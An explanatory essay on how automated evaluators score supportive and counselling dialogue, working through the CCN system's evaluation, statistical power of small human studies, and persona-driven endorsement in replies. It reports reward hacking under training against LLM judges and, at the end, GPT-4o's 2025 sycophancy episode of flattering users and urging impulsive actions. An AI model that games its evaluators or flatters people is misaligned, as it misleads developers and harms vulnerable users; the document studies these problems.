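# Do higher scores from automated evaluators mean better supportive dialogue?

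## Automated evaluators of supportive dialogue and what a higher score can mean

Supportive dialogue is conversation meant to help a person in distress or difficulty. It ranges from everyday comfort between friends to counselling-style talk, and many research groups now build language models to provide it. Much of their work draws on *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (2021), in which Liu, Zheng and colleagues define emotional support as reducing a person's distress and helping them understand and work through their challenges. They focus on support from peers, friends and family rather than professional counsellors. The supporter explores the problem, comforts the person and helps them act, in whatever order the conversation needs. The person seeking help rates the intensity of their bad feeling from 1 to 5 before and after the chat, and Liu, Zheng and colleagues count the support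 as successful if the rating falls. In one example chat, it fell from 5 to 2.

That measure requires a person with a problem in every conversation. Researchers now often use a learned evaluator instead, which is a model that scores dialogue based on training with human labels or a rubric in its prompt. When a new version of a system scores higher, the dialogue may have improved, or the system may have picked up whatever this particular evaluator happens to reward. Readers can't tell which from the scores alone.

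### Why machines do the scoring

Human rating is slow and expensive. Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, asked three experts with psychiatric training to rate 1,000 short conversations, each with ten candidate replies. One conversation took 5 to 10 minutes, and the whole set took roughly 80 to 170 hours. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) reports that the human part of its evaluation of counselling replies took 218 hours and cost $10,528, while about 46,755 calls to commercial models in the same project cost $500.

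The gap widens as the tests grow. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checked 18 chatbots for safety with teenagers by running 32,555 simulated conversations against 22 criteria. A model scored all the conversations, and clinicians reviewed 30 of them. At the pace of Badawi's experts, one person would need roughly 2,700 to 5,400 hours to read them all, and probably longer, since the conversations run up to 20 exchanges. Qualified readers are also scarce. *Mind Companion* (Kamber, Brogna and colleagues, 2026) cites a World Health Organization figure of 13 mental health workers per 100,000 people as the global median.

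Automatic scoring predates the use of language models as evaluators. Metrics such as BLEU count how many words and phrases a reply shares with a reference reply that a person wrote. A kind and useful reply can share almost none. *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* (2026) describes how the field therefore moved to having people role-play someone seeking help, and then to simulation because role-play is expensive to scale.

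### Four kinds of evaluator

A small classifier can learn from labels that people assign under a rubric. For *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020) trained eight crowdworkers to label 10,143 pairs of posts and replies from online support forums. The workers marked three ways of expressing empathy, each as absent (0), weak (1) or strong (2). One of the three is interpretation. If someone writes that an anxiety attack is coming, the reply "I understand how you feel" gets a 1 for interpretation and "This must be terrifying" gets a 2. The classifier learned to reproduce such labels with about 80% accuracy. It scores the empathy a reply expresses, and Sharma and colleagues note that the person reading the reply may perceive it differently.

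Evaluators can also be trained on preferences. Annotators pick the better of two replies to the same message, and from many such choices a model learns to give any reply a single score, which is higher for the kind of reply annotators chose. *ESCRAG-R1* (2026) builds an evaluator this way and then uses its scores to train a counselling model. A learned evaluator used like this is called a reward model. The preferences don't have to come from people. *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025) trained its reward models on synthetic ones and hired two psychotherapists to check their quality.

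An LLM judge is a general large language model with a prompt that tells it what to look for, so it needs no special training. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual formats for its judgments: a score from 1 to 10, a yes or no, or a choice between two answers. The judge in *SAFE-Teen* checks a whole transcript against one criterion, such as whether the chatbot offered a diagnosis, and returns pass, partial or fail. *VERA-MH* (2026) breaks its rubric into up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no, starting with the most severe harms. Once the judge finds a failure in one area, it skips the remaining questions there.

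A simulated user is a model that plays the person seeking support, and some simulated users also report how they feel. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Sentient Agent as a Judge*, give theirs a personality, a backstory, a goal and a hidden intention. After each reply it updates a numerical emotion score and then writes its next message. The score at the end of the conversation is the system's grade. A simulated user who secretly just wants to vent might drop from 50 to 42 on receiving a list of tips. (In *SAFE-Teen* the simulated teenager only supplies its half of the conversation, and the judge does the scoring.)

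### Reporting, selecting and training

The same evaluator can serve different purposes, and some do more than others to shape a system around its score. Reporting does the least, because the team runs the evaluator once, after finishing the system, and publishes the result. The evaluator will have quirks, but the system hasn't been adjusted to fit them.

Selecting replies by score can favor those that the evaluator overrates. In best-of-n selection, a system drafts n replies and keeps the one that the evaluator scores highest. If two drafts are equally good but the evaluator overrates one by 0.2 points and the other by 0.9, the system will always keep the second. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, cites work by Landesberg in which a judge's overall agreement with people mispredicted the quality of replies chosen this way. An evaluation that appears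 only to report scores can also involve selection. Kamber and colleagues compared three language models inside their therapy agent and deployed the one that did best in the evaluation, which is sensible but is also best-of-n selection, applied to three models instead of n drafts.

Training on an evaluator's scores adds the most to the gap between higher scores and better support. In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a dialogue model writes six replies at each point in a conversation. An LLM judge scores all six against a rubric that another model wrote for that moment, and training shifts the dialogue model towards the replies that scored well. This strengthens any habit that raises the score, whether or not it helps anyone, and prolonged training can lead to reward hacking. An LLM judge may also supply the preference labels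 from which a reward model learns. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the ordinary uses of such judges. The judge's errors then reach the trained system through the reward model.

### The score-gain identity

Call the property that a score should track the target quality, and call the difference between the score and that quality the evaluator error. Then, for any system,

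score = target quality + evaluator error

This is true by definition. Write it once for an old system and once for a new one, subtract, and the result is

score gain = real gain + change in evaluator error

An old system might have a target quality of 3.0 on a 5-point scale, and a new system 3.2. If the evaluator overrates both by 0.8, the scores are 3.8 and 4.0, and the 0.2 difference equals the real gain because the errors cancel. If it still overrates the old system by 0.8 but the new one by 1.3, perhaps because the new one uses phrases that this evaluator scores highly, the scores are 3.8 and 4.5. The published gain is then 0.7, of which 0.5 is change in error. If it overrated the new system by only 0.6, both systems would score 3.8 and the scores would not show the real improvement.

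A lenient evaluator can still be useful for comparing systems. Badawi and colleagues found that their four LLM judges rated empathy 0.58 to 0.82 points higher than the human experts did on a 5-point scale. If a judge inflated every system's score by the same amount, comparisons between systems would not change. The study's statistical model has one term for a judge's constant tendency to score high or low and another for any difference in how it treats particular systems. Subtracting one system's score from another's removes the first term but not the second.

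Target quality is not directly observable, so in practice people put reference ratings in its place, meaning the human ratings against which they check an evaluator. Kamber and colleagues published enough numbers to work the identity through. They took ten moments from real therapy sessions and paired the therapist's actual reply with one from GPT-5.2. Eleven mental health professionals rated both replies from 1 to 7 without knowing which was which, and an LLM judge rated the same twenty replies. Treating the experts' ratings as the target gives the following:

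| Dimension | Gain by experts | Judge's error, therapist | Judge's error, GPT-5.2 | Change in error | Gain by judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 1.54 | 0.29 | 1.15 | 0.86 | 2.40 |
| Interpersonal effectiveness | 1.74 | 0.91 | 1.27 | 0.36 | 2.10 |
| Collaboration | 2.13 | 0.62 | 1.09 | 0.47 | 2.60 |
| Absence of counterproductive elements | 1.72 | 2.02 | 1.90 | −0.12 | 1.60 |
| Overall | 1.78 | 0.95 | 1.35 | 0.40 | 2.18 |

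The judge's scores show the right direction on every row. Overall, they show a gain of 2.18, compared with 1.78 in the experts' scores, so a little under a fifth of the judged gain comes from the judge's error differing between the two sources. The size of the judge's errors is a poor guide to how much they distort the gain. On counterproductive elements, the judge overrates both sources by about two points, and the errors almost cancel. On understanding, its scores are nearly accurate for the therapists but not for GPT-5.2, so it exaggerates the gain more there than on any other row.

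I would not lean on the exact figures, as the sample is ten pairs.

Kamber and colleagues report a standard deviation of 1.58 for the judge's overall scores on the therapist replies, so a change in error of 0.40 could easily be chance. The experts' ratings are also only a proxy for quality. Across the larger set of 320 moments, GPT-5.2's replies averaged 84 words and the therapists' averaged 30. Kamber and colleagues suspect that longer, more structured answers may get higher ratings without being better therapy.

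The identity is useful even without human ratings when several evaluators score the same pair of systems. Huang and colleagues used three LLM judges to compare their trained model with the strongest earlier method on EMPA, a benchmark of empathy over whole conversations. The gain was 55.43 points with Gemini-2.5-Pro as judge, 43.67 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 13.02 with GPT-5.5. Some of that spread could come from differences in the dialogues, if each judge saw a fresh set. But the real gain doesn't depend on the judge, so changes in error would have to explain much of the fourfold difference. All three judges scored the new model higher, and fifteen human annotators with psychology-related backgrounds also favored it, picking its reply 51.5% of the time in a blind choice among three systems.

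*Echo-N1* (2025) also provides direct evidence that an evaluator's accuracy depends on who wrote the replies. It trained a reward model for empathy that agreed with human preferences on 93.3% of test pairs from the same annotators as its training data. When another language model, Kimi-K2, wrote the candidate replies, agreement fell to 69.0%, where chance is 50%. An evaluator used to score a new system will almost never have been trained on that system's replies.

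### Reliability and validity

In measurement theory, an evaluator is reliable if repeating the measurement gives the same answer, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues link poor reliability to random error, which makes scores vary between repetitions, and poor validity to systematic error, which pushes scores in the same direction each time. Averaging over more replies reduces random error but not systematic error.

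A program that scores supportive replies by counting their words would be perfectly reliable, because it would always give the same reply the same score, but plainly invalid. Run on the replies that Kamber and colleagues collected, it would rank GPT-5.2 first, then Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and the human therapists, the same order as the LLM judge's overall scores. The judge's scores evidently reflected more than length, since GPT-4.1-mini's replies were on average under three words longer than the therapists' but scored 1.56 points higher. Still, a word counter can get a ranking of four systems "right" without measuring the quality of support.

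Automated judges can keep the same verdict even when the quality they are assessing changes. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested judges with two kinds of edit. A valid judge should keep its verdict when an edit leaves the quality in question alone, and change it when an edit slightly alters that quality. The judges that were steady under the harmless edits scored 0.945 for steadiness but only 0.319 for responsiveness to the meaningful ones.

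An apparent test of an evaluator's validity can be closer to a test of its consistency. Zhang and colleagues report that their simulated user's emotion score correlates at 0.82 with the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire that psychologists use to assess counselling relationships. DeepSeek-V3, not a client, filled in the questionnaire after reading the simulated user's inner thoughts, and it was also the default model behind the simulated user. The correlation shows that the emotion score fits the thoughts the model wrote alongside it, but it provides little evidence about whether a person in the same conversation would have felt better.

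## A published gain examined: a system for support without dependency

Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation (CCN) is a 2026 dialogue system designed to support people without making them dependent on it. A warm chatbot can still do harm over time, for instance by reassuring an anxious person so readily that they come back before every decision. CCN's evaluators scored it 0.25 points higher than an ordinary fine-tuned model. Its developers acknowledge that the gain might come from patterns specific to their evaluators, but they give two reasons to think the dialogue itself improved. A small human trial pointed in the same direction, and the supportiveness scores stayed level while the total rose.

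### How CCN picks a reply

CCN runs on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open language model that the developers fine-tuned for supportive dialogue. The model receives the conversation and a short description of the user. In one example, the user is a student who wants to finish coursework without burning out, has ruled out all-nighters, and likes encouragement but not pressure. The student's vulnerability is listed as 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. The student writes that they are falling behind and keep thinking of staying up all night to catch up.

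CCN drafts five replies to such a message. Four of them use fixed temperatures of 0.2, 0.55, 0.80 and 1.05, where a higher temperature means more random word choice. The temperature of the fifth depends on a "care signal" m, which a small network computes from the conversation and the user's description:

temperature = max(0.35, 0.90 − 0.40m)

With m at 0.72, the temperature would be about 0.61. The more vulnerable the user seems, the more conservative the wording of this draft.

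Four learned evaluators then score every draft from 1 to 5. Each is a small text classifier that the developers trained on labels from a rubric. One scores support for the user's autonomy, one the risk of encouraging dependency, one the risk of coercion, and one supportiveness. CCN combines the four into a single number, the utility, and sends the draft with the highest:

U = 1.00 × autonomy − 1.00 × dependency − 1.25 × coercion + 0.35 × supportiveness − 0.03 × length penalty

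The developers set the weights by hand. The length penalty grows with the number of characters in the reply.

They illustrate the choice with a low-temperature draft that scores 4 for autonomy, 3 for dependency, 2 for coercion and 4 for supportiveness. It loses to a care-conditioned draft with 4, 1, 1 and 3, which is less supportive but much lower in risk. (The utilities printed beside these drafts are 0.30 and 0.85. The formula gives −0.1 and 2.8 on the raw scores, so the developers either rescaled the scores or meant the table only as an illustration. The ranking of the drafts is the same either way.)

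This is best-of-n selection with five drafts, and because the same evaluators also report the final result, it inflates the reported score.

### Where the 0.25 comes from

The utility is a weighted sum, so the gain splits into one part per evaluator. Multiplying the change in each average score by its weight gives roughly the following:

| Evaluator | Weight | Contribution to the gain | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
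| Coercion | −1.25 | 0.20 | 80% |
| Dependency | −1.00 | 0.03 | 12% |
| Autonomy | 1.00 | 0.02 | 8% |
| Supportiveness | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0% |

The developers credit the improvement mainly to lower dependency and coercion risk, but nearly all of it comes from lower coercion. The 0.03 improvement in dependency risk is small for a system meant to avoid dependency. If coercion had the same weight as dependency, the same replies would have produced a gain of about 0.21.

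In terms of the score-gain identity, we therefore mainly need to explain the behavior of one small classifier. Either CCN's replies really are less coercive, or they contain more of the wording this classifier has learned to associate with low coercion. Phrases such as "it's up to you" are obvious candidates, but a reply can include one and still press the user hard towards a particular choice.

The evaluators scored CCN above the baseline in 136 of 200 comparisons, level with it in 58 and below it in 6. CCN's design may explain part of this lead. One of its five drafts, the low-temperature one, uses settings that the developers label as the baseline's. When that draft matches the baseline's reply, CCN is unlikely to lose, because it can keep the draft and tie or switch to one with a higher utility and win.

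The margin also depends on which model CCN is compared with. The developers trained another version of the model by preference optimisation, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse replies. CCN beat that version by only 0.07, so preference optimisation alone accounts for about 0.18 of the 0.25 margin.

An ablation, which tests parts of the system separately, suggests that most of the gain comes from giving the evaluators varied drafts to choose from, rather than from the care signal. Care-conditioned decoding alone scored below the fine-tuned baseline. The developers attribute this mainly to a lack of variety under its conservative settings, and describe the care signal as a way to add safer drafts to the pool rather than a method that works alone. With all five drafts available, CCN chose the care-conditioned one in 17% of cases, slightly less than the 20% expected if it chose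 evenly. Because the gain seems to depend on the evaluators' choices, their accuracy matters even more.

### Supportiveness and the verbosity argument

The developers argue that verbosity doesn't explain the gain, because supportiveness scores stayed about the same across systems. If longer replies or other superficial changes had inflated the scores, they reason, supportiveness would have gone up.

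The first premise is surprisingly true, since three of the four systems have exactly the same average supportiveness, 3.615. If those averages cover the same 200 cases as the comparisons, each of the three systems' scores total 723. Some overlap is natural because CCN sometimes keeps a draft like the baseline's, but the two systems' replies must have differed in at least 142 of the 200 cases, where they received different utilities.

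An evaluator that responded to those differences would be unlikely to give identical totals. CCN's selection rule also rewards supportiveness, though with a weight of only 0.35, so the supportiveness score should rise somewhat unless the more supportive drafts also tended to score worse on risk. The developers' own example shows that this trade-off can occur. A simpler explanation is that the supportiveness evaluator gives nearly every competent reply the same score. In that case, the steady average is no evidence about verbosity, because longer replies would have left it steady too.

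The second premise, that superficial changes must act through supportiveness, is even weaker. A longer reply has more room for qualifications and reminders that the decision belongs to the user, which the coercion classifier could score favorably. Since 80% of the gain comes from coercion, that classifier is the one to check for this effect, which the supportiveness average can't rule out.

The length penalty counts in the developers' favor because it makes CCN slightly less likely to pick a long draft. But its weight is small, and they don't report reply lengths, so readers can't tell whether CCN's replies were longer or shorter than the baseline's. Even if the lengths were equal, stock phrasing could still explain the gain. The developers also don't report how accurate the four evaluators are on labelled replies kept out of training. They did run such a test on the network that predicts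 a user's vulnerability, and its predictions correlated with the labels at 0.668. Testing the coercion classifier this way would have been far more useful, because so much of the result depends on it.

### What 24 human comparisons can show

For the human trial, one annotator read 24 pairs of replies, four from each of six categories of problem, and rated every reply on the same four dimensions as the evaluators. The annotator preferred CCN's reply in 14 pairs (58.3%) and the baseline's in 10. The utility based on the annotator's ratings was 0.39 higher for CCN. The developers think this suggests that the evaluators capture something meaningful, but they call the trial a pilot whose results are "directional rather than conclusive".

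With only 24 pairs, which system wins more often is weak evidence of which is better. If the two systems were equally good and every choice were a coin toss, CCN would still win more than half of the pairs 42% of the time, and would win at least 14 of them 27% of the time.

A confidence interval shows the range of true preference rates that fit the result. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared ways of computing one on simulated data. The standard formula assumes that averages follow a bell curve, and on small samples it usually gives intervals that are too narrow. Even with 100 data points, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval. For 14 out of 24, that interval runs from 39% to 76%, so people could prefer CCN's replies less than half the time or as often as three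 times out of four.

The usual formula gives 39% to 78%, so the choice of method hardly affects the overall result. It would matter a lot in a breakdown by category. If CCN had won all four pairs in one category, the usual formula would give an interval from 100% to 100%, which implies no uncertainty despite the tiny sample. The Wilson interval would run from 51% to 100%.

How many pairs would have been enough? The answer depends on the statistical power the study should have, meaning its chance of finding a significant difference when a real one exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives an approximate formula for choices between two replies:

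n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² / (4δ²)

Here δ is the distance of the true preference rate from 50%. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from wanting 80% power. For a true preference of 58.3%, δ is 0.083 and n is about 283. Because δ is squared, halving the difference makes the study four times as large:

| True preference for the new system | Pairs needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
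| 55% | 785 |
| 58.3% | 283 |
| 60% | 197 |
| 65% | 88 |
| 70% | 50 |
| 75% | 32 |

With 24 pairs, CCN had to win at least 18 for the result to be significant. If the true preference rate is 58.3%, that happens only about 7% of the time. The true rate would have to be about 79% for a test this size to usually reach significance.

Dialogue research has had this problem for years. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) opens with a comparison of two dialogue systems. If 65% of people truly prefer one system, a study with 25 raters has roughly 30% power, while one with 100 raters has over 80%. Card and colleagues also warn that small studies that reach significance tend to exaggerate the effect. In CCN's case, a win would have been significant only with a preference of at least 75% in the sample, even if the true preference were 58%.

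These calculations assume independent judgments, but all 24 came from one person. Lee gives a correction for judgments that tend to agree because they share a source. If one annotator's choices correlate at just 0.001, the required number of pairs rises from 283 to about 394. Once the correlation passes 0.0035, no number of pairs from that annotator is enough. Collecting more would measure this person's taste more precisely, but the developers want to know about people in general.

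It would also be a mistake to treat the pilot's 58.3% as the true preference. Lee suggests running a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments and putting its estimate into the formula to see whether a full study is affordable. Sim (2019), in *Should treatment effects be estimated in pilot and feasibility studies?*, objects to using pilot estimates this way in clinical trials. A pilot gives a rough idea of the effect that researchers may find, but the size of the main study should depend on the smallest effect worth finding, which is a matter of judgment. For CCN, about 31 pairs would be enough if the true preference is at the top of the pilot's interval, but the study would need almost 20,000 if it is 51%. So 283 pairs is a sensible target only if 58% is roughly the smallest preference worth finding.

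Pilots are also unreliable for deciding whether to run a full trial. Sim cites simulations in which researchers proceed to a full trial whenever the pilot's estimate exceeds a minimum worthwhile effect. They proceeded after 19% of pilots when the treatment had no effect, and stopped after 19% when its true effect was twice the minimum.

Small pilots are still useful for other things. The tutorial *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* recommends them for trying out a procedure and showing that it is feasible. Sim adds that a pilot can give an initial estimate of how much the ratings vary, which helps in planning the main study. For a system like CCN, a pilot with at least two raters could show whether they understand "coercion" in the same way. A pilot could also show how long each pair takes to rate.

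Lee also stresses that an inconclusive result is not evidence that two systems are equal. The pilot doesn't count against CCN, and its result would fit well with a true preference of 60% or 65%.

The pilot result is, however, hard to reconcile with the evaluators' scores. They scored CCN higher in 136 of 200 cases, and splitting the 58 ties evenly gives a win rate of 82.5%, which is above the top of the annotator's interval. If people preferred CCN that often, a result as low as 14 out of 24 would turn up about once in 200 pilots. The developers picked the 24 examples by hand, so these may have been unusually close cases, and an overall preference can depend on things that the utility leaves out. Even so, the pilot's evidence that CCN is better is weaker than its evidence that this annotator and the evaluators disagree about how often it is better.

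Human-rated utility rose by 0.39, more than the evaluators' 0.25, but the two figures come from different sets of cases. Calculating the change in evaluator error would require the evaluators' gain on the same 24 pairs. The annotator also used the evaluators' four dimensions, so agreement on utility could show at most that the evaluators apply the rubric correctly, not that the rubric describes good support.

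### Ten real conversations

CCN's test cases are synthetic and built from templates. The developers explain that problems such as overprotection are hard to isolate in real conversations. To see whether the evaluators work outside this setting, they took ten conversations from ESConv, the collection of 1,300 human support chats that Liu, Zheng and colleagues published in 2021. The developers converted each conversation's emotion label into a vulnerability score and had the baseline model write replies.

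Average utility was 0.037, compared with 0.162 on the synthetic cases. The developers argue that a positive utility confirms that the evaluators produce meaningful scores on real conversations, and that utility fell because real conversations are harder. But an evaluator that ignored the text and always returned its average scores from the synthetic set would also produce a positive utility, 0.162. The drop could mean that the baseline coped worse with real problems, or that the classifiers were less accurate on unfamiliar text. Human ratings of the ten replies would have helped show which explanation was right.

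More importantly, the test included only the baseline. The developers left the full system for later because computing power was limited, so the test can't confirm or refute the published gain. It shows little more than that the evaluators can run on real conversations.

### The data that would have decided it

Human coercion ratings would have settled most of the question of whether the published gain of 0.25 was real. Several raters could have scored both replies in each of the 200 test cases without knowing which system wrote which reply. If their coercion ratings fell by as much as the classifier's did, the 0.20 would be a real gain by the rubric's standard. If their ratings didn't change, the 0.20 would be a change in evaluator error, and at most 0.05 of the published gain would remain. Reply lengths for the same cases would also have been easy to report.

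The same ratings could show whether the classifiers are good enough to stand in for a human rater. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 examples. It leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether the model's labels match the remaining annotators' labels about as well as the missing person's did. The original test requires the same people to label every example. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) drops that requirement, which suits a project where each rater has time for only part of the set. It replaces one of three human labels per item with the model's and measures how much agreement falls. By default it allows a 10% rise in disagreement, so if agreement among the humans is 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, the mixed panel has to reach about 0.56.

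About 100 items are often enough for this version. Across 20 datasets, language models passed in only 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each. Both tests were designed for large language models, but they need only the labels, so they would also work for CCN's small classifiers. The items should include equal numbers of replies from each system. Computing the average error separately for each system would also help, because a classifier can pass overall and still score one of them too high.

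For overall preference, the developers would have needed about 300 pairs, drawn at random from the test cases and divided among several raters. Rating them would be a modest amount of work, taking 5 to 10 hours in total at the pace of the experts in the study by Badawi and colleagues, or three times that if three people rated every pair. Some of the pairs should have compared CCN with the preference-optimised model, since the pilot included only the weaker baseline and did not test the remaining 0.07 margin. Testing that smaller margin might well require more than 300 pairs of its own.

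## What counts as better support: felt comfort, trained judgement and later effects

Even a full set of human ratings would have shown only whether CCN's gain was real by CCN's own rubric. Raters could agree that the new replies are less coercive while the people who receive them feel no better supported, or rely on the system more. Before a team can say how much of a score gain is real, it has to choose which quality it wants to improve. The three serious candidates are how supported the person feels, how trained raters judge the reply, and what happens to the person afterwards, including their distress, autonomy and reliance on the system.

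### One grievance and two replies

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that a friend left them out of a birthday dinner to humiliate them. The friend actually thought they were away that week. A warm reply might say how painful this must be and that the friend clearly doesn't respect them. A more careful reply would also say that being left out hurts, but then ask whether the friend could have had another reason.

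The warm reply probably feels better that evening. A counsellor who read both would likely prefer the careful one, because the warm reply states the friend's motive as fact when nobody in the conversation knows it. A month later, the person who got the warm reply may have ended a friendship over a misunderstanding.

There is a good case for each target. Only the person seeking support knows whether they feel understood, and someone who feels judged may leave before hearing any useful advice. Trained raters can notice risks before any harm occurs, including risks that a distressed person has no reason to look for. Later effects are the reason for offering support, and Liu and colleagues include them in their definition of it.

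Each target also has a weakness. Liu and colleagues measure the change in distress over a single chat, which is closer to felt comfort than to later effects, and the warm reply could score very well on it. Trained raters see only a transcript, which usually gives one side of a story. Later effects take weeks to appear and depend on much besides the conversation, and one can improve while another worsens. For example, a person's anxiety might fall because they now check every decision with the chatbot. CCN's dependency classifier could estimate such reliance only from the wording of one reply.

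### What readers missed

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a language model sides with a person's version of events and whether ordinary readers notice. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, 2,991 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. The model answered each post three times: once with no special instructions, once as the writer's close friend and once as the writer's licensed therapist. Two LLM judges from other companies, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, scored the replies, and the analysis covers the 8,930 that both judges rated.

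The judges looked for nine behaviors. They marked each as present or absent and rated the strength of those present from 1 to 4. Chi and colleagues then ran a factor analysis, which groups measurements that tend to rise and fall together, and found three groups:

- **Soothe** covers comfort: treating the person's feelings as understandable, calming them down and affirming their worth.
- **Reframe** covers other ways of seeing the situation: suggesting a different explanation, describing a general psychological pattern, or disagreeing with the person about who is to blame.
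- **Endorse** covers agreement with the person's account of other people's motives or of who was at fault, along with language that raises the emotional temperature.

Endorse and Soothe were almost uncorrelated (0.04), so a reply's warmth is a very poor guide to whether it confirms the person's reading of events. The soothing behaviors each appeared in 80% to 93% of replies, while the endorsing ones appeared in 19% to 40%.

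Both personas made the replies more soothing than the default, but they moved the other two factors in opposite directions. The figures below are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. The third column is the friend's shift minus the therapist's, and the last is that difference after Chi and colleagues adjusted for reply length.

| Factor | Friend vs default | Therapist vs default | Friend minus therapist | Same gap, adjusted for length |
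|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | +0.35 | +0.48 | −0.13 | no reliable difference |
| Reframe | −0.08 | +0.22 | −0.30 | −0.17 |
| Endorse | +0.21 | −0.10 | +0.31 | +0.43 |

Length therefore explains the therapist persona's lead in soothing and part of its lead in reframing, which would make sense if its replies were longer and had more room for both. Length doesn't explain the friend persona's extra endorsement, which grows after adjusting for length. An evaluator that rewarded only soothing would favor the therapist persona, but possibly only because its replies were longer.

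The friend persona was 13 percentage points more likely than the therapist persona to endorse by stating someone's motives or the likely outcome as fact, and 7 points more likely to do so by agreeing about blame. The personas didn't reliably differ in emotional amplification, such as getting angrier on the person's behalf. Replies to venting contained more endorsement than replies to requests for advice, and the gap between the personas was also wider for venting. An earlier run with GPT-5.3 and differently worded personas produced effects in the same directions but of different sizes. The therapist persona cut endorsement by more than twice as much in that run, so the exact figures are specific to one model and one set of prompts.

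Chi and colleagues then asked 94 adults in the United States to rate the 90 replies to 30 of the posts. Each participant read one post and its three replies, without knowing which persona had written each reply, and filled in a simplified version of the rubric. Two expert annotators from a university counselling programme had independently rated 60 of the same replies. A majority of the lay raters identified endorsing behavior in 18 of the 30 cases (60%) where both experts had marked it as present, and correctly marked it as absent in 86% of the cases where both experts saw none.

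The lay raters also found the personas about equally helpful. On a scale from 0 to 4, the default averaged 2.73, the friend 2.87 and the therapist 2.78. The raters could tell the styles apart to some extent, guessing the persona correctly 48% of the time, when chance would give 33%. A team choosing between these personas on helpfulness ratings would have had no reason to avoid the one that endorsed more.

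The 60% estimate for missed endorsement is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 42% to 75%. That interval is probably too narrow because the 30 cases are single behaviors, and up to three could come from the same reply. Lay raters also missed a third of the expert-confirmed reframing, so the study doesn't establish that endorsement is much harder to notice than other behaviors.

Equal helpfulness is even weaker evidence, because the personas didn't differ enough to test whether readers like endorsement. Suppose readers rate a reply half a point higher when it states someone's motives as fact. If the friend persona does this in 13 more replies per 100 than the therapist persona, its average rises by less than 0.07 points. The estimated difference between friend and therapist was 0.10, with a 90% interval from −0.08 to 0.27, so readers could like endorsement quite a lot and the personas would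 still look equal. (The gap in endorsement may have been wider in the 30 posts, which Chi and colleagues chose to cover both high and low endorsement.) Comparing the helpfulness of endorsing and non-endorsing replies, regardless of persona, would be a more direct test.

The participants were also reading about other people's troubles. Someone whose own friend had left them out of a dinner might rate the warm reply very differently, probably higher.

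### When endorsement is right

Some grievances are justified. If a woman writes that her partner hit her, a good reply can say that he was wrong and that she did nothing to deserve it. Under the rubric in *What Users Cannot See*, such a reply would score 3 out of 4 for agreeing about blame. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that moral agreement may affirm a person who has suffered unfair treatment, and that tentative agreement can build rapport. They told the judges to describe what a reply does without assessing whether it was appropriate.

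The factors can't be used directly to measure quality. Telling someone that they did nothing wrong counts as Reframe if they were blaming themselves, and as Endorse if they were blaming somebody else. The statement could be right or wrong in either case. A system trained only to lower its Endorse score would learn to withhold agreement from people who deserve it, including victims of abuse, and would probably seem evasive to everyone else.

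Chi and colleagues propose calibration as the better standard, meaning whether a reply treats an uncertain interpretation as settled or leaves room for others. A trained rater can often judge this from the text, but neither the rater nor the model can determine whether the friend meant to humiliate anyone.

The experts also had trouble agreeing on what counts as endorsement. Their kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.80 for Soothe and 0.69 for Reframe but only 0.40 for Endorse, which is moderate at best. With 60 replies, the interval for the Endorse kappa runs from 0.04 to 0.64. The test of lay raters counted only cases where both experts agreed, so it excluded the contested ones.

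The main reason to prefer experts over users is that experts can notice problems that users miss when a response comforts them. But two experts using the same rubric often disagreed about the behavior users are most likely to miss for this reason, which weakens the case for trained judgment where it should be strongest. Both LLM judges agreed better with the average of the two experts (0.63 and 0.65) than the experts did with each other. Chi and colleagues warn against treating this as evidence that the judges outperform the experts, because averaging two people's scores removes some of each person's quirks.

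In their study, Chi and colleagues didn't follow anyone over time or measure later effects. They think endorsement could plausibly contribute to escalation, and they compare it to co-rumination, in which friends keep going over a problem together and feel worse for it.

### How user approval misled OpenAI

A much larger conflict between felt approval and the other targets came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fueling their anger and urging impulsive actions.

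OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score each answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers, and that the changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

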